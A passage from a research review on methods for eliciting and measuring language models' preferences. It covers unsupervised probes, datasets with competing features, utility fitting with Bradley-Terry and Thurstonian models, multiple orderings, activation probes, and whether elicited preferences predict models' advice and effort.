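Their experiments also show a problem with scoring probes on an opposed dataset. A probe trained without labels sorts answers into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is "true". The usual solution is to score both directions against the gold labels and keep the higher score. On an opposed dataset, a probe that found only quality should score 0%, but this method would give it 100%. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in the capitalism experiment by setting the direction on texts about other topics. With sun poems,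 the experimenter could set it on separate pairs that have a clear answer unrelated to the sun.

Later work has tried to repair CCS and has extended the test to other methods. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS already removes one salient difference, whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", but that the next most salient one need not be knowledge. It therefore sorts the activations into clusters and rescales each cluster separately, so that a prominent feature like Alice's opinion no longer dominates. Canavan and colleagues tried this on maths problems with a professor's opinion in the prompt and found no appreciable improvement. In a forum post on their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had estimated a 70% chance that the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency would not be directly helpful either.

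### Competing features that differ in salience

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues extended the design to methods that only prompt the model, such as bootstrapping. They also tested combinations of many probes and probes trained on an easier task with known answers (which of two numbers is larger). They did not run ICM itself. Their experiments on competing features used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

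Their first dataset consists of GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model has to say which is correct. In each experiment they picked one of the two solutions at random and attached a feature to it:

- agreement, where the prompt adds that a professor said the answer is the one in that solution
- punctuation, where the solution gets extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops
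- tense, where the solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present

Because the choice was random, none of these features was related to correctness. The professor's remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, the punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points and the tense by less than 2. Since all three features were equally uninformative, the differences must come from how the model treats them. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

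Some of the 10-point drop with the professor may instead come from the model giving sensible weight to a source that happens to be worthless here. Outside an experiment, a professor's answer is usually good evidence, and nothing in the prompt tells the model that this professor is picking at random. Exclamation marks are never informative, so that explanation doesn't work for them. A competing feature that is normally informative is a harder test than one that never is, and anyone who builds a dataset should know which kind they have included.

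The other two datasets need no added features because each item already has two labels. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for accuracy and political leaning. These two labels are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels that include toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt specifies which label to use, for instance "The given political statement is factually correct."

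| Dataset | What the prompt asked for | What most methods returned | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | political leaning | political leaning | none |
| LIAR | factual correctness | political leaning | combinations of probes based on principal components |
| Civil Comments | toxicity | toxicity | none noted |
| Civil Comments | sexual explicitness | toxicity at least about as much as explicitness | bootstrapped prompting |

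Half of these results look like successes. A researcher who had tested only the prompts about political leaning and toxicity would have concluded that the methods follow the prompt. Only the reversed prompts showed that the methods return much the same thing either way. The experimenter can take the same precaution with the poems by scoring the same 400 pairs twice, once with a prompt about the sun and once with a prompt about quality. If the labels hardly change, the prompt does not determine them.

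The exceptions each helped on only one dataset, combining probes on LIAR and bootstrapping on Civil Comments. With two datasets and this many methods, one or two methods would probably do well on at least one dataset by luck.

These results are discouraging for recovering idiosyncratic preferences, which are unlikely to be the most salient feature of a pair of options. A method that returns political leaning even when explicitly prompted for accuracy is unlikely to return an unprompted fondness for the sun, unless training has made that fondness salient.

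### Tying two features together and then separating them

In the datasets described so far, the competing feature is independent of the target from the start. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) begins with two features that always occur together. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who might always pick an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. These choices fit a user who cares about avoiding harm and a user who cares about formality equally well. The benchmark then swaps the pairing, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally, or one that is fair and writes formally.

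The nine models followed the underlying value in 30% of 104,725 trials and the surface feature in the rest, and every model was below 50%. The number of examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to go by the value raised it only to 33%. The rate was 51% for tradition but much lower for most values.

Ashkinaze and colleagues showed that the options were clear. People who learned which value a user cared about picked the intended option in 91% of 200 trials, and people matched each option to its pair of features correctly in 98% of 210. A bias towards particular values doesn't explain the result either, since adjusting for it changed the rates by only 0.003 on average.

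The 30% measures which feature the models tend to use when either fits the examples. It is not an error rate, because the examples don't settle which feature the user cares about. Going by formality is a legitimate guess, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. None of the models is newer than April 2025, and current ones may rely less on surface features.

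The benchmark teaches through examples in the prompt, so it does not test elicitation, but its design is useful to anyone who plants a preference. If the sun poems in the training comparisons also rhyme more often, the model may learn to prefer rhyme. A test set with the same overlap would not reveal this. The experimenter has to include pairs in which the sun poem doesn't rhyme and the other poem does, and check which one the model chooses.

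### Choosing items on which models disagree

So far, the experimenter has started with a target rule and built the pairs from it. With a native preference, the experimenter has no rule yet and is looking for questions on which one model differs from the others. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, developed a filter that could find such questions, although they built it to find gaps in the written guidelines that companies use to shape their models.

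They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, the user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will save 50%, with no caveats, so following the instructions conflicts with giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered each request. Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose it to 6 for answers that strongly favour it, and scored every answer. The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value has the larger spread. The cut-off is 1.5. A standard deviation can't be more than half the distance between the highest and lowest score, so at least two models must be 3 or more points apart for a request to pass. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement, and 43,960 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

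Items of this kind make it hard to score well by guessing what most models would choose. A second filter from the same work is better suited to idiosyncratic preferences. It selects answers that differ by at least 4 points from those of at least 9 of the other 11 models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most answers of this kind.

But an item may pass the filter by chance. The formula uses only one score per model for each value, so it can't separate a lasting difference from a one-time unusual answer. Suppose twelve models all have the same preference and each picks option A 90% of the time. The chance that exactly one of them picks B on a given question is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or 38%, so a filter that keeps questions where one model disagrees with the rest would keep about 38% of them, even though the models' preferences are identical. If the experimenter then asks the model that picked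 B the same question again, it will pick B only 10% of the time.

The remedy is to choose the items using one set of answers, then ask the model again and use only the new answers to decide what it prefers. If the golden labels come from the answers used to choose the items, the dataset will contain preferences the model doesn't have, and a sound elicitation method will score badly for failing to find them.

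Real differences between models may also have causes other than preference. Zhang and colleagues describe how Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet responded differently to a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute the difference mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had placed around Opus. The refusal would recur every time the question was repeated, so someone has to read the answers to catch such cases.

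Selection also brings back the problem of opposed features. If the model disagrees with the majority on every item, a method that follows the consensus will score 0%, but one that always predicts the opposite of the consensus will score 100%. Adding an equal number of items on which the model agrees with the majority makes the consensus independent of the golden labels, so both shortcuts score 50%.

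### Are these datasets too artificial?

One objection is that these datasets test methods on problems nobody will ever have. Real poems don't come in pairs with a coin flip behind them, and real users don't prefer formal language in every case. The researchers concede much of this. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their perfect overlap a "worst-case" scenario. Canavan and colleagues write that some of their datasets are not very realistic. One of these mixes maths problems with political opinions to see whether methods become less confident when a question has no correct answer, but the two kinds of item were so different that some methods learned to tell maths from politics instead. Canavan and colleagues still consider most of their datasets clearly more realistic than earlier tests of this sort.

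The objection has some force against the exact numbers, because a 10-point drop caused by an invented professor doesn't predict how large the drop would be on legal documents. It is weaker against the finding that a method can follow the wrong feature when that feature is more salient than the right one, since one clear case is enough to show this. Standard benchmarks are also artificial, in ways that make the methods look better. Canavan and colleagues argue that they often contain no feature more salient than the truth, have equal numbers of true and false items, and include only questions that the model can answer. Anyone who dismisses the harder datasets as unrealistic should doubt the standard benchmarks at least as much.

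The controlled datasets also have golden labels, which real uses of elicitation mostly lack. A method that picks up the wrong feature on the sun poems gets a bad score, but its answer looks like any other when nobody knows the model's preferences. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a flaw "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They apply the warning to their own benchmarks too, since a method could pass all of them and still encounter a competing feature that nobody thought to include.

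## Measuring a preference the model already has

The sun poems have golden labels by design, but for a preference the model already has, researchers must derive the labels from the model's choices. They usually offer the model many pairs of options, then score the options to account for its choices.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a researcher wants to know which cheeses a model prefers. The standard procedure has six steps.

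1. List the options, say 50 cheeses. The scores will only compare these cheeses with one another, so they can't show whether the model favours cheese over anything else.
2. Ask about every pair, in both orders and in several wordings. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used four wordings for each task. They also labelled the two options with random letters, because a model may favour "A" over "B" whatever the letters stand for.
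3. Repeat each question. A model normally samples its answers with some randomness, so a single "gouda" could come from a model that picks gouda 55% of the time or 95% of the time.
4. Discard answers that name neither option, and count them. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases. If the refusals fall mostly on certain pairs, the remaining answers may give a distorted picture of those pairs.
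5. Fit a utility model, which gives each option a score and predicts choices from the differences between scores.
6. Test the fitted scores on pairs that the fit did not use.

The number of comparisons in step 2 grows quickly, because n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered all 10,296 pairs of 144 options, but 500 options would make 124,750. Researchers with long lists therefore ask about only some of the pairs. Blumer and colleagues compared each of their 200 names with two others. That is enough to find out whether names starting with a vowel tend to win, since many pairs provide evidence about this, but two comparisons are too few to learn much about any single name.

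The most common utility model is the Bradley-Terry model. If option i has score θᵢ and option j has score θⱼ, then

P(the model picks i over j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

If gouda has a score of 1.0 and cheddar has a score of 0.0, the model should pick gouda with probability e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.0) = 2.718/3.718, or 73%. Scores of 6.0 and 5.0 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2.0 gives 88%, and a difference of zero gives 50%.

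Fitting works in the other direction, from choices to scores. If the model picked gouda over cheddar 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting score difference is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. With 50 cheeses, a computer searches for the scores that make all the recorded choices most probable. An option that won every comparison would have no finite best score, so Chawla and colleagues add a mild assumption that score differences are modest.

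The scores also predict choices that the model hasn't been asked to make. If gouda scores 1.0 above cheddar and cheddar scores 1.0 above feta, gouda should beat feta 88% of the time. Step 6 checks these predictions. The researcher should set aside whole pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did, not just some of the answers to each pair. Otherwise the scores are fitted to some answers about gouda and feta, then tested on the rest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fits predicted more than 85% of the held-out choices, though whether such scores also predict behaviour is a separate question. Accuracy is limited by how consistently the model answers when asked the same question again.

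Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this kind of fit to models' values. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. To save questions, their procedure chose the pairs likely to be most informative. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each option varies from one choice to the next around an average μ with standard deviation σ:

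P(the model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1.0 and 0.0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the result is 76%, close to the 73% from Bradley-Terry. The main practical difference is that the Thurstonian model can describe a chooser whose valuation of brie varies much more than its valuation of gouda.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". But consistency doesn't show what the choices are based on. A model that always picked whichever cheese comes first alphabetically would have no cycles, and its scores would predict held-out pairs perfectly.

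### Subtracting what other models share

A good fit also does not show that a preference is idiosyncratic. All five models that Blumer and colleagues tested favoured larger numbers, choosing them in 70–79% of comparisons depending on the model. A utility model would fit each model's choices fairly well, but a researcher could have predicted most of those choices from any of the other four models. Parikh cites a similar result from a Center for AI Safety project, in which models forced to choose between states of the world ranked them almost identically.

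To find what is peculiar to one model, the researcher has to subtract what other models share and any general habit of responding. The formula of Kriegmair and Wulff does this for ratings. Suppose three models rate three cheeses from 1 to 9:

| | Gouda | Cheddar | Brie | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Model C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cheese's average | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

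Models A and C both give gouda a 6, but A tends to give high ratings. We would expect a model with no tastes of its own to rate a cheese at the cheese's average plus the model's average minus the overall average. For A and gouda this is 5 + 7 − 5 = 7, so A's 6 is one point below expectation. For C it is 5 + 4 − 5 = 4, so the same 6 is two points above. Only C rates gouda higher than expected, and this difference needs to recur in repeated ratings before we can rule out noise.

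With so few models, C also pulls the averages towards itself. Comparing C with A and B alone raises its deviation on gouda from two points to three. With a small panel, it is therefore better to exclude the model being tested from the consensus.

Forced choices need slightly different treatment. A habit of rating everything high can't affect the results, because the model has to reject one option each time, and swapping the order balances out a preference for the first position. Models can still differ in how decisive they are. If two models rank the cheeses identically but one chooses more firmly, that model's scores will be more spread out, and subtracting the other model's scores will leave differences that look like tastes. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation removes most of this effect. The researcher can then subtract the other models' average score for each cheese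 and check whether the remaining differences recur in a second round of questions.

Kriegmair and Wulff found that the shared trait, or consensus, made up an average of 32.1% of the variance in ratings across scales. Idiosyncrasy made up 16.9%, and general rating habits and noise together made up the remaining 51%. The share for idiosyncrasy differed widely between scales, at only 4.8% for valence (how pleasant a word is) but 34.0% for how strongly a word is associated with a gender. To see how much idiosyncrasy their method would report when there was none, they simulated data without it 100 times for each scale, and the estimate stayed below 0.033%.

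They also tested whether a model's deviations form a pattern. For each model, they predicted its deviations on one of the 14 scales from its deviations on the other 13, then made the same prediction from other models' deviations. The specificity ratio divides the share of variance that a model's own deviations predict by the average share that other models' deviations predict. A ratio of 1 would mean that other models' deviations predict as well, on average, as the model's own. The averages for the ten models ran from 1.74 to 3.43, compared with 1.16 to 1.49 for the raw ratings, so subtracting consensus and bias made the individual pattern easier to distinguish.

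A ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions are, though, because a ratio of 3 could come from predicting 30% of the variance instead of 10%, or 3% instead of 1%. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the deviations persist when the words appear in context.

### Unusual answers that many models share

Subtracting the average isn't always enough, because departures from a consensus can follow their own pattern, as Parikh's census of one-word answers shows. The census began in July 2026 with 44 models. By October it covered 105, with 96 prompts such as "Name a tree." and up to eight answers per model to each prompt.

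Parikh scores an answer by how surprising it is in view of what all the other models said:

surprisal = −log₂[(times other models gave this answer + 1) / (all their answers + number of distinct answers)]

In an invented example, suppose the other models gave 832 answers to the cheese prompt. They named 20 distinct cheeses, including cheddar 600 times and gouda 40 times. Cheddar then scores 0.5 bits and gouda 4.4 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is the average score of all its answers.

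A high score can come from a stable unusual preference or from answering more or less at random. To separate the two, Parikh also scored only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, dropped from 3.04 bits to 1.95, so much of its high score came from inconsistent answers. Claude Fable 5 hardly changed, going from 1.76 to 1.81. Across 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, so a study of native preferences should state which setting it used.

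A model may consistently differ from the consensus and still give a common answer. When models don't name ketchup as a condiment, they name mustard 91% of the time. When they don't name apple as a fruit, they name mango 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, each answered mango in all eight runs, so the answer isn't unique to Claude Fable 5 even though it differs from the consensus answer, apple. An elicitation method could score well on such an item by guessing the most common second choice.

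The same problem affected Parikh's search for pairs of models with similar tastes. Of the 5,460 possible pairs among 105 models, Parikh first found 259 that gave the same rare answers more often than random partners would. But two models that both avoid the most common answer will match on rare answers more often than two that usually give it, even if they have nothing else in common. A separate test that took this habit into account flagged 515 pairs, many of them from the same family of models. Models that avoid the top answer also differ in how rare their answers are. Some nearly always give the second or third most common answer, while others name something obscure. Once Parikh controlled for both habits, no pairs were left.

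This doesn't prove that no two models share a taste. Parikh attributes the zero result to the test's lack of power, since two models have few rare answers in common across 96 prompts. Pooling the pairs by family increased the power. Parikh measured how much more relatives (models from the same family) overlap in their uncommon answers than unrelated models do, giving rarer matches more weight. This excess was 6.01, compared with 2.66 in simulations that kept each model's two habits but redrew the particular words. Of the 93 models in families with at least two models, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with about 43 in the simulations.

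So some unusual preferences probably belong to a family of models rather than to one member. If a researcher subtracts the consensus of a panel that contains only one Claude model, a preference common to all Claude models will look peculiar to that one. The obvious remedy is to include several models from the same family, although they don't always have similar preferences. Chawla and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, two open models from Google, on moral dilemmas and found a correlation of only 0.06 between their rankings.

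### One ordering or several

Researchers who fit a utility model assume that the language model has a single ordering of the options and that any inconsistency is noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open models. They used four sets of 50 items and asked which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

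Chawla and colleagues used a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks gouda over brie 60% of the time and brie over cheddar 70% of the time. If all its choices come from one set of scores plus the same kind of noise for every option, it must pick gouda over cheddar at least 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts 78%. They measured how far choices fell short of this 70% minimum, then simulated 1,000 datasets from the closest single ordering to see how large a shortfall chance could produce. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger. Keeping the wording and the order of the options the same didn't remove it.

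GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, made circular choices about whom to sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The size of the violations varied a lot. With the wording and order fixed, the average shortfall for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas was about 9 percentage points more than chance would produce. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 points. With enough repetitions, even an excess that small is statistically significant, but a single ordering describes those choices almost perfectly.

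Failing the test also doesn't rule out every model with a single ordering, because the test assumes equal noise for all options. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues lets the noise differ between options. Suppose brie always beats cheddar, while gouda has a higher average utility than both but its utility varies widely from one choice to the next. Gouda might then beat brie 63% of the time and cheddar 75% of the time. These results break the rule, which requires gouda to beat cheddar every time because brie does, even though the average utilities have a single ordering.

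Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several orderings and that each answer comes from one of them. In their mixture model, ordering k is used with probability πₖ, and each ordering has its own scores and its own rate α of answering by coin flip:

P(the model picks i over j) = sum over k of πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · (Bradley-Terry probability under ordering k)]

To check whether the extra orderings helped, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

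If a model uses several orderings, averaging its answers can hide all of them. Suppose half its answers follow gouda > brie > cheddar and the other half follow cheddar > brie > gouda. If gouda has an 88% chance of beating cheddar under the first ordering and a 12% chance under the second, the average is 50%. The other pairs also average to 50%, so a utility model gives all three cheeses the same score. The researcher then concludes that the language model has no preference, when it has two strong ones.

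Other combinations produce choices that a single ordering can't explain. Suppose half the answers follow gouda > brie > cheddar and half follow brie > cheddar > gouda, this time without noise. Gouda then ties with brie, and brie always beats cheddar, so under a single ordering gouda should always beat cheddar too. Instead, it wins only half the time. The test detects this kind of violation, and the mixture model can use it to work out the two orderings.

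However, the mixture model can't help either when exactly opposed orderings occur in equal shares. It uses only the number of times each option beat each other option, and those counts are the same as for a model that picks at random. Asking about several pairs in one conversation might get around this. If the model keeps to one ordering throughout a conversation, picking gouda once should make it more likely to pick gouda again. But it may also repeat itself just to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

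Averaging the human answers to the moral dilemmas can conceal disagreement among them. Chawla and colleagues found that 59% of the answers followed an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% followed one that protects doctors, executives and other high-status people, and 15% followed a third. Gemma 4 31B matched only the majority ordering.

To check whether the method can find orderings that are really there, Chawla and colleagues ran a positive control on synthetic data. They invented sets of orderings, generated choices from them, and checked whether the fit returned the originals. With one ordering, the recovered scores matched the true ones almost perfectly (a correlation of 1.00). With five, the correlation was still 0.95, but the less frequently used orderings were recovered less accurately. They describe recovery as faithful up to four orderings, although the tests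 they list used one, two, three and five. The fit also failed when most answers were coin flips, or when there were many orderings that closely resembled one another.

That limit matters for some of their results. They allowed at most five orderings, and the effective number, which gives less weight to rarely used orderings, was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas and 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations. Both are close to the maximum and in the range where recovery gets worse, so the individual orderings in these fits deserve little confidence. The synthetic data also came from the same mixture model that the fit assumes, so the test shows that the fitting works if models choose in this way, but checking whether they do requires the real data.

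The evidence is mixed on whether models have more than one preference ordering. Five of the seven models appeared to have more than one for jokes, but a mixture of orderings predicted held-out jokes only slightly better than a single ordering did. Gemma 4 31B appeared to have only one ordering for moral dilemmas, even though its choices violated the rule for a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across items.

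A model can produce several orderings without having several preferences. When asked about the populations of 50 cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use three orderings. Denver ranked 41st in the one it used most, but third in the other two, which together accounted for 41% of its answers. Population is a matter of fact, so this looks like confusion about Denver. A model could also produce several orderings of cheeses if it confuses two of them. Asking it to describe each option would be a simple check.

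### Reading a preference from activations

Besides choices, a model's activations can also provide evidence of its preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which task to complete from pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks, and used the choices to fit a utility for each task. Then they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations at the end of a task prompt, to predict that task's utility.

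The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of training, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could reach these figures without finding a preference. If a model likes maths problems, for example, the probe could simply recognise maths. To see how well a probe could do from content alone, Gilg and colleagues trained a second one on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. This probe learned from the same utilities but had no access to the activations of the model under study. The original probe did better for both models, and its lead grew on topics absent from the training. The activations therefore contain information about the model's choices that this encoder did not capture from the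 text, though a better encoder might narrow the gap.

A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma to play various characters and measured each character's utilities from its choices. An evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's, so a baseline that always predicted the assistant's preferences would do slightly worse than guessing on that character. The probe trained only on the assistant reached a correlation of +0.24. It beat the baseline for every character tested, and so did probes trained on the other characters.

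So the probe did more than return the expected preference. But the result is weak, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil character's utilities.

A related experiment used 500 harmful tasks, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Gilg and colleagues added a response to the conversation that carried out the request, then read the probe at the end. For the assistant, the probe scored the harmless version higher. For the evil character, it scored the harmful version higher, while the encoder's scores did not reverse. But the clear reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at that point in the conversation. In Qwen, the difference shrank without changing sign.

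Gilg and colleagues also gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by a subject or found it dull. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. In 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma, the task that matched the altered sentence showed the largest change in score. This is close to recovering an idiosyncratic preference, since nobody could guess the subject from most models' preferences. But the preference was stated in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would find one produced only by training.

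To test whether the probe's direction affects choices, the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, reversing the sign moved the chance of picking the first task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. None of the methods they tried had a comparable effect in Qwen. A probe trained on ordinary Qwen also failed almost completely on a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, so a probe trained on one model may not detect unusual preferences in a retrained copy.

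The character experiments also complicate the idea of a native preference. If a short instruction can reverse a model's choices, its "own" preference has to mean the one it shows without such an instruction. That default seems fairly robust, at least for Gemma. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." to the prompt produced utilities that correlated at 0.975 with the originals on a sample of 200 tasks.

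### Changes in the question and the list

Even rewording the question, a much smaller change than a new character, can alter the result. Blumer and colleagues examined 21 combinations of a feature and a type of item, such as names that start with a vowel, and compared how often options with the feature won under each of their 50 wordings. Each wording had 400 answers, so if exactly one option in every pair had the feature, chance alone would shift the win rate by about 2.5 percentage points. In all 21 combinations, the win rates varied more than chance could explain. Preferences among numbers mostly varied more than those among names or fictional cities.

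Some of this variation is systematic. Commands tended to favour the first option more than other wordings did. Questions using words of judgment or decision produced stronger preferences than questions about beauty or feelings. A wording that favoured the first option for names usually did so for cities too, so a researcher can test wordings on unrelated items and drop those with a strong order effect.

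This is a problem if the fitted scores are to serve as golden labels. Labels from a single wording may reflect that wording more than the model's preference. Averaging over several wordings doesn't necessarily fix this, because two that push the choice in opposite directions can cancel out, just as two opposed orderings do. A better test is to fit the scores on some wordings and predict the choices under others. If the model picks gouda over cheddar when asked "Which do you prefer?" but cheddar over gouda when asked "Which would you choose?", the pair has no reliable label, and the researcher should leave it out or report it separately.

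The list of options also affects the result, especially if a model writes it. When Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 fictional cities, it produced them in themed runs, including 18 from the computer game *The Sims 4*. In later comparisons, the same model favoured ancient cities, mythology and the *Sims* names under almost every wording, and disfavoured names based on medieval trades or chess. Someone who looked only at the length or sound of the names would have missed this preference.

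Gilg and colleagues tested how much their utilities depended on the choice of tasks by leaving out each of their five task sources in turn and refitting on the rest. The new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.93 to 0.99, so no single source had much influence on them. The internal direction that their probe learned for predicting the utilities was more sensitive. Without the tasks from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original, where 1 would mean the same direction.

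## Checking an elicited preference against other measures and behaviour

If a utility model predicts held-out choices well, the language model answers one kind of question consistently, but the utility scores may not apply beyond that kind of question. Researchers have no golden labels for a native preference, so they rely on two weaker kinds of evidence: whether independent measures of the preference agree, and whether it predicts what the language model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences.

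Agreement between measures is weak evidence if they share a flaw. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' questionnaire answers shifted towards the socially desirable end of each trait as they were asked more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. Two questionnaires with this bias could agree that a model has a trait it shows nowhere else.

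### From rankings to advice and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of evidence in five unnamed leading models. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. The options were 72 entities to which a user might donate money.

The researchers first measured each model's preferences in two ways. The model chose between the entities in all 2,556 possible pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. It also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. A model could also produce this agreement by using the same arbitrary order both times, so the researchers checked alphabetical order, the most obvious one. It had almost no correlation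 with the preference rankings (0.06 to 0.09).

The models then gave advice in separate conversations. A user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' recommendations followed their own rankings closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

These figures are less impressive because the measures were similar. The "preference" question was which entity has the most positive impact on the world, and the ranking question was which is best for the world. A user who asks where to donate is asking nearly the same thing. The figures still show that a model's judgment of these entities is stable and carries over into its advice.

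Refusals are a more independent measure, since the model isn't reporting anything about the entities when it declines to choose. For the main experiments, Slama and colleagues had the models begin with a statement of compliance, which prevented most refusals. Without it, the models needed more attempts to give an answer when the pair included entities they ranked low. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.83, again in all five models. Three of the models called the donation a personal decision in 51–61% of their refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of entities and in 96–99% for the highest-ranked quarter.

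The last test was whether the models would work harder for entities they preferred. A user asked a question from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and promised to donate the prize money to a named entity if the answer was right. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they ranked highly, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third tended to be less accurate for entities it ranked highly, with a correlation of −0.24 on the larger set of questions, which missed the threshold set in advance, and −0.29 on a smaller set, which met it. The other two models showed no significant relationship.

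The model with a correlation of 0.64 was only slightly more accurate for its most preferred entities (89.5%) than for its least preferred (88.9%). Each entity's accuracy is an average over 9,427 questions, so even a tiny difference can show up as a regular pattern. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises.

On longer tasks, in which the models used tools to research questions or solve security puzzles, no model did significantly better for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite. Slama and colleagues warn that this part of the study could not have detected a small effect, and a rough calculation supports them. Each model made 1,325 attempts at the research tasks for each group of entities. If it succeeded 50–80% of the time, the difference in success rate between the groups would have a standard error of at least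 1.5 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of 0.6 points.

The study correlates each model's advice with that model's own ranking. Testing for an idiosyncratic preference also requires comparing the advice with other models' rankings. If another model's ranking predicted the advice just as well, the agreement would only reflect what the models share.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

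*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* takes the question about effort further. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and political policies. Across these 28 fits, the utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were very coherent by the usual standard.

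The next experiment used the outcomes as rewards. A model had to write an essay for a competition and was told that if its essay won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model wrote one essay for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two essays without knowing which outcome each was written for. The experiment also covered grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese.

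When the judges did not call a tie, they favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable advantage.

A result like this would mean little if the models could not write any better or the judges could not tell. Three other comparisons make that unlikely:

| What changed in the prompt | How often the judges favoured the changed version |
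|---|---|
| an appeal to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% |
| "world-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| a harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models also could have done better work than they did for the outcomes they preferred. An appeal for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, but work done for a preferred outcome won only 48.6% of comparisons with that same prompt. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays made no difference.

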